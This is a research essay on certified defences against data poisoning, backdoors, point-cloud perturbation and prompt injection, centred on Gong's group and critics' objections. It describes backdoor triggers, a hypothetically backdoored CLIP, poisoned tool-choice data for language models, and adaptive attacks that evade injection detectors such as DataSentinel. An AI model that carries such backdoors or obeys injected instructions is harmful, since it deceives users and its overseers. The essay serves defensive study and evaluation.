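Bagging needs base classifiers that can learn from very few examples, and nearest neighbors needs distances that reflect what an image shows. Raw pixels work poorly for both, so defenders have a reason to use features from a network that someone else has already trained. Jia and colleagues used one such network, Inception-v3, in their bagging experiments on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy rose considerably. With features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, the certified accuracy of k nearest neighbors on CIFAR-10 rose by 43.0 percentage points against 500 poisoned examples.

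Both results assume that the pretrained network is clean. The certificate covers only poisoned examples among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, which would be much harder to check. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in CLIP, images carrying the trigger could all get similar features and the same wrong neighbors, so every vote could be wrong even with no poisoned examples in CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues recognized this problem and based their main results, including the MNIST comparison, on histograms of oriented gradients. These describe the directions of edges in an image using a fixed formula, so there is no training for an attacker to corrupt.

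The nearest-neighbor paper also reports certified accuracy against backdoor attacks, which is close to its certified accuracy against ordinary poisoning. To compute it, Jia and colleagues put a white square in the bottom right corner of every test image, 5 pixels wide on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, and certified the predictions for those images. The results therefore don't show how accurate the classifier would be against other triggers. A different trigger could give an image different neighbors and a smaller lead, and an attacker is free to choose the worst one. The theorem does apply to any given input, so a defender can certify a suspicious image as it arrives.

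Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, address this by subsampling the training set and adding noise to the training examples and the test input. Bagging is a special case of their method. One certificate can then cover both a number of poisoned examples and every trigger that changes the input by less than a set distance. Large triggers are still a problem. For example, a white 5-by-5 square on the black border of an MNIST digit is an ℓ2 change of 5, well above the radii that smoothing usually certifies. Unlike bagging's certificate, theirs also assumes that the attacker can't insert or delete training examples.

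### Point clouds

A point cloud is a set of points on the surface of an object, such as the set a self-driving car's laser scanner produces. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel the object by adding, deleting or moving a few points. The training data are clean and the attacker changes only the input, but the problem has the same form as poisoning because most items in a large set are genuine and a few are not.

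*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore applies bagging's argument to the points of a single object. It classifies many random subsets of the points and returns the most common label. It needs only one base classifier, trained on such subsets, instead of the 1,000 that bagging trains. PointGuard draws the subsets without replacement, which changes the formula slightly, but the certificate is still tight.

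Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, using 2,048 points per object and subsets of 16 points. If an attacker modifies 30 points, about 21% of the subsets contain at least one of them. The label is then safe if it leads by more than about 42 percentage points. Certified accuracy against this attack was 69.7%. An undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 0% under a known attack, and it was only slightly more accurate than PointGuard without an attack.

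Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise also had a certified accuracy of 0%, which was inevitable in this test. The attacker may move a point anywhere in the space, an ℓ2 distance of up to about 3.5. At the noise level used, σ = 0.5, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 1.9. Smoothing therefore can't certify a prediction against one arbitrarily moved point, let alone 30.

DUP-Net, an empirical defense that discards outlying points, is a more informative comparison. When a known attack deleted 50, 100 and 150 points, DUP-Net's accuracy was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7%. PointGuard's certified accuracy, which holds for every attack that deletes the same number of points, was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%.

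*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random subsets with fixed ones, much as Levine and Feizi had done for training data. It hashes each point's coordinates to assign the point to one of 400 groups, classifies every group that has any points and takes a majority vote. An added or deleted point affects one group, and a modified point affects at most two. An attacker who modifies 50 points can therefore affect at most 100 groups, so a label that wins by 300 votes to 100 is safe if it wins ties. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses points to land in particular groups, because the proof assumes the worst arrangement.

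This removes the failure rate, which Zhang and colleagues consider unacceptable for a system that classifies point clouds continuously. It also keeps the margin that PointGuard loses to estimation, and runs the classifier 400 times per object instead of 10,000. Classifying an object took about half a second.

On ModelNet40, with 10,000 points per object, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% against 50 perturbed points and PointGuard had 0%. The size of that gap depends on the subset size used for PointGuard. Zhang and colleagues chose subsets of 256 points so that its accuracy without an attack would match PointCert's. About 73% of such subsets would contain at least one of 50 modified points, so no lead in the vote could be large enough to certify a prediction. With the original subsets of 16, the share would be about 8% and many objects could have certificates, though PointGuard would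 be less accurate without an attack. The result can't be compared with the earlier 69.7%, because those objects had about a fifth as many points.

PointCert's fixed groups became too sparse to classify well when an attack deleted thousands of points. PointGuard was more accurate in those tests because each of its subsets still had the full number of points.

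## Proof or testing: Gong's argument and the objections to it

A defender who chooses PointGuard over DUP-Net may give up a few percentage points of accuracy for a proof. Gong's case for doing so comes partly from his own statements and partly from papers he co-wrote.

### What Gong has said

In April 2021 the Pratt School of Engineering announced that Gong had won a three-year, $360,000 Young Investigator Award from the Army Research Office. In the announcement he says the project should develop training techniques that resist adversarial examples and poisoning and "guarantee that the resulting AI will make correct predictions". The phrase "provably secure" is the announcement's wording, not a quotation from Gong, though it matches the grant's title on his Pratt profile, "Provably Secure Machine Learning". In the announcement's paraphrase, he also predicts that with enough research and training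 data, scientists will be able to build programs mathematically proven to be secure against these attacks.

The quotation overstates what a certificate guarantees, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy is closer to what Gong described, but computing it requires the correct labels, which nobody has for new photographs once a system is in use. Gong was talking to a university news office, so it would be unfair to treat the sentence as a technical claim.

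In the introductions to its joint papers, the group argues more narrowly that adaptive attacks keep breaking empirical defenses and that certified defenses are meant "to end the cat-and-mouse game". This argument is as much the group's as Gong's, and Jinyuan Jia is the first author of several of the papers.

As a reason to choose certified defenses in practice, the argument needs four premises:

1. Empirical defenses fall to adaptive attacks.
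2. A certificate covers every attack within its limit.
3. That limit matches what real attackers do.
4. The cost in accuracy and computing is acceptable.

### A broken defense and a proven one

In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) first break an empirical defense and then propose a replacement that they prove is robust. In federated reinforcement learning, many agents, such as robots, learn by trial and error in their own surroundings. They send updates to a server, which combines them into one shared policy, a rule for choosing actions. Malicious agents can send updates designed to ruin the policy. The empirical defense, FedPG-BR, compares each update with the median and discards those that differ too much in direction or size. It had held up well against earlier attacks.

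Fang and colleagues designed an attack that turns the combined update as far as possible from its proper direction, then uses the size that does the most damage. On Cart Pole, a standard pole-balancing task, the attack cut the reward under FedPG-BR from 500 to 101.4. An attacker who could see only the malicious agents' updates still cut it to 242.6.

Even critics of certificates accept that this happens regularly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe the same cycle of defenses and attacks in *Position*, and add that an attacker needs to find only one undefended route. The premise is still a generalization from past cases. Adaptive attacks slightly weaken some defenses and completely defeat others, and it's hard to know in advance which will happen.

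The replacement works like Levine and Feizi's partitions, with agents in place of training examples. The server hashes the agents' IDs to sort them into K groups, each group trains its own policy, and the policies vote on every action. As with those partitions, an action is guaranteed to stay the same as long as its lead in votes is at least twice the number of malicious agents, or more than twice if the runner-up would win a tie.

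For actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to push, the defense returns the geometric median, the action with the smallest total distance to the K proposed ones. If the number of malicious agents n′ is less than K/2, they can move the result by at most 2w(K − n′)/(K − 2n′), where w is the largest distance between any group's action and the final action before the attack. With five groups, that is about 2.7w for one malicious agent and 6w for two. This is a much weaker guarantee than an unchanged action, because a change of 6w could easily make the pole fall.

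The experiments used far more malicious agents than either theorem covers in that setup. By default, 9 of the 30 agents were malicious, but with five groups, even a unanimous vote certifies an action against only two. The ensemble with FedPG-BR still earned the full 500 on Cart Pole under the new attack, though the theorems don't guarantee that score. The protection probably came from the robust rule that each group used internally, since the ensemble remained vulnerable when the groups simply averaged their updates. Certifying an action against nine malicious agents would take at least 18 groups, with fewer than two agents each on average, which would defeat the purpose of learning together.

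There is little to dispute in the mathematics for attacks inside the limit, but the software may be open to dispute because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Cullen and colleagues note that researchers in differential privacy ran into rounding problems when they examined how their methods would be used in practice, and they cite a 2024 paper by Jiankai Jin and colleagues on attacks that exploit rounding against certified robustness. They want certification code to be checked openly, as OpenDP, a shared software project for differential privacy, does with its code and proofs. A defender can reasonably answer that this is an engineering problem, and that software can round every step toward a smaller radius.

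### Does the limit match the attacker?

The main objection in the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* is that adversarial examples can have certificates too. If an attacker alters a stop sign until most noisy copies get the label "yield", the wrong label has its own certified radius. A certificate therefore can't show whether anyone has tampered with an input. As an extreme case, Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75, which makes it useless even though it certifies every input.

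The defender has a good reply if the attacker stays within a known limit. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5 and someone moved it by less than 0.5, the original image lies inside the certified region and has the same label. The certificate therefore proves that the attack didn't change the label, though it doesn't reveal that there was an attack. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but nothing enforces the limit. A real attacker can move the image by 2 and get a wrong label that is itself certified to 0.5.

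The certificate may also measure distance in a way that doesn't suit the attack. If it covers ℓp changes up to r, and the attacker's budget is in another norm ℓq with q larger than p, the guaranteed radius in the attacker's norm shrinks to

d^(1/q − 1/p) × r

where d is the number of pixel values. A common test on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. This is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one value, so for an ℓ2 certificate the factor is 1/√3072, or about 1/55. Covering that attacker would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.7, several times the radii that most CIFAR-10 images get. Rotating or shifting a picture is worse still. It changes many pixel values by a lot, although a person sees the same object.

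The same formula lets a defender convert a certificate from one norm to another, though the converted guarantee is weaker, and researchers have since proved certificates for other distances, including the number of edits to a sequence. But the best answer to the norm problem is the Gong group's work on graphs, training data and point clouds. Those certificates limit the number of changed edges, examples or points, and for training examples and points they don't limit how much each one changes. Cullen and colleagues deliberately focus on altered inputs, so their argument about norms hardly affects these certificates. A defender still has to judge how many items an attacker could control, and trust any pretrained features.

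Cullen and colleagues also object that many certified regions are too small to rule out adversarial changes that a person can't see. They argue that a radius means little by itself, because a distance of 2 from an example may cover every other example in one dataset and none in another. They add that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't represent the data that most users have. These objections are fair, but they concern how useful certificates are, not whether they are valid. A certificate for an input holds whatever dataset the input came from. The share of inputs with a large enough radius may differ between datasets, but defenders can measure it on their own labeled data.

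A more surprising objection is that certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows the certified radius knows where adversarial examples can't be and can start searching farther out. In earlier work, Cullen and colleagues used this to construct better attacks. Binghui Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that attackers can also use certificates to find the weakest nodes in a graph. The position paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* suggests nearly the opposite, that an AI agent could attach a certificate to its response so that users or other agents could decide how far to rely on it.

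Keeping the certified radius secret seems to offer little protection, because under the usual threat model the attacker knows the network and can estimate the radius without help. No attack inside the radius can succeed, however much the attacker learns. Knowing the radius does make it easier to search for attacks outside it, which matters more when the radii are small.

Finally, Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections, a result they call "security theater". They agree that an incomplete defense is better than none, but think false confidence could outweigh the gain. Their main evidence is an analogy with differential privacy, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising. That is weak evidence for a prediction about how companies will behave. Still, the 2021 article is a small example of the problem,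 since a reader could easily conclude from it that a certified system gives correct answers.

### What the proof costs

The accuracy lost by using a certified defense varies too much between tasks to support a general conclusion. PointGuard was only slightly less accurate than an undefended classifier, while the 2019 smoothed classifiers could certify a correct label for fewer than half of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

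Computing requirements are harder to compare, and Cullen and colleagues complain that papers rarely give users enough information to do it. Smoothing needs many runs of the network, but they can happen at the same time on separate processors, each with only enough memory for the model. Running thousands of copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values through every layer, typically needs a single pass, but that pass takes so much memory and time that it limits the size of the network. An international competition, VNN-COMP, compares methods like interval bound propagation under the same conditions but leaves out smoothing.

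A certified defense may protect against more than its proof covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* certifies a language model's choice of software tools when an attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the training data. In separate tests with practical backdoor attacks, splitting the data and voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. This extra protection is empirical, so an adaptive attack might remove it.

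### Prompt injection

Since 2023 Gong has worked on both proven and tested defenses. dblp's list of his publications, *Neil Zhenqiang Gong*, includes papers on provably robust recommender systems (2023) and certifiably robust image watermarks (2024), as well as the federated learning paper and about a dozen papers on prompt injection (all 2025). In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process, such as a web page comment telling the model to send readers to a malicious link.

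The funding changed as well. The Army grant ran from 2021 to 2025. Gong's Pratt School of Engineering profile lists a National Science Foundation grant for 2025 to 2029 called "Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks", a title that does not include the word "provably".

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) detect injected instructions with a second language model. They ask it to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the key doesn't appear in the answer, the text has probably hijacked the model. They train this detector to be unusually easy to hijack, alternating between optimizing attacks to evade it and updating it to catch them. Against nine existing attacks, the detector missed at most 7% of contaminated texts, with almost no false alarms.

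The paper offers no certificate. It tests adaptive attacks by someone who knows everything except the key, and in most cases the detector missed at most 6% of them. But it missed 87% when the user and the attacker both wanted the model to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The attacker then needs no instruction, only wording that changes the model's answer, so the attack is an ordinary adversarial example, the kind that first led the group to certificates.

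*PromptLocate* (Yuqi Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the injected passage after a detector has flagged a text. Jinyuan Jia is also an author. The method splits the text into segments, finds those with injected instructions, then looks nearby for content that doesn't fit the rest. The team tested it on eight existing attacks and eight adaptive ones. In their main benchmark, removing the passages it found reduced the average attack success score to 0.09 or less for every attack. PromptLocate also has no guarantee, and it misses any attack that the detector misses. The paper lists localization "with provable security guarantees" as future work, so the group evidently still wants proofs.

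Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, train a simple classifier on the language model's internal signals. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average and missed 1.4% of contaminated ones. Adaptive attacks with full access to the model and the classifier succeeded at most 2% of the time. However, each attack had only 100 optimization steps, and the paper proves no limit on how often a stronger attack could succeed.

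Zou and colleagues also tested DataSentinel on two sets of long documents, where it flagged every clean text as contaminated. It had produced almost no false alarms in its own paper six months earlier. Good test results can therefore fail to carry over to longer inputs, even without an adaptive attack. A certificate wouldn't have prevented this, since the errors were on clean texts.

In these papers, neither Gong nor his colleagues explain why the group turned from proofs to tests for prompt injection. Liu and colleagues come closest when they say that a decade of research has shown perfect robustness to be "highly challenging", so systems need detection as well. That is a reason to add a detector, but it doesn't explain why the detector has no certificate.

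One obstacle is that the attacker in DataSentinel's threat model may rewrite the entire text, so a vote over parts of the text would have no clean majority. PromptLocate's attacker controls only some of the text, such as a few of a product's reviews, which is closer to the setting of bagging and PointGuard.

Other researchers have proved guarantees by restricting what an AI agent can do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for a design that permanently removes the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The guarantee doesn't depend on the language model resisting the injected instructions. It requires that the attack's schedule is fixed in advance and that each injection makes a single tool call. It doesn't cover a model that decides when to obey by inspecting a secret, tools whose replies depend on the call,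 or an untrusted planner. Jia and colleagues object more generally that when a defense restricts actions, an attacker may be able to do harm using only the actions it still allows.
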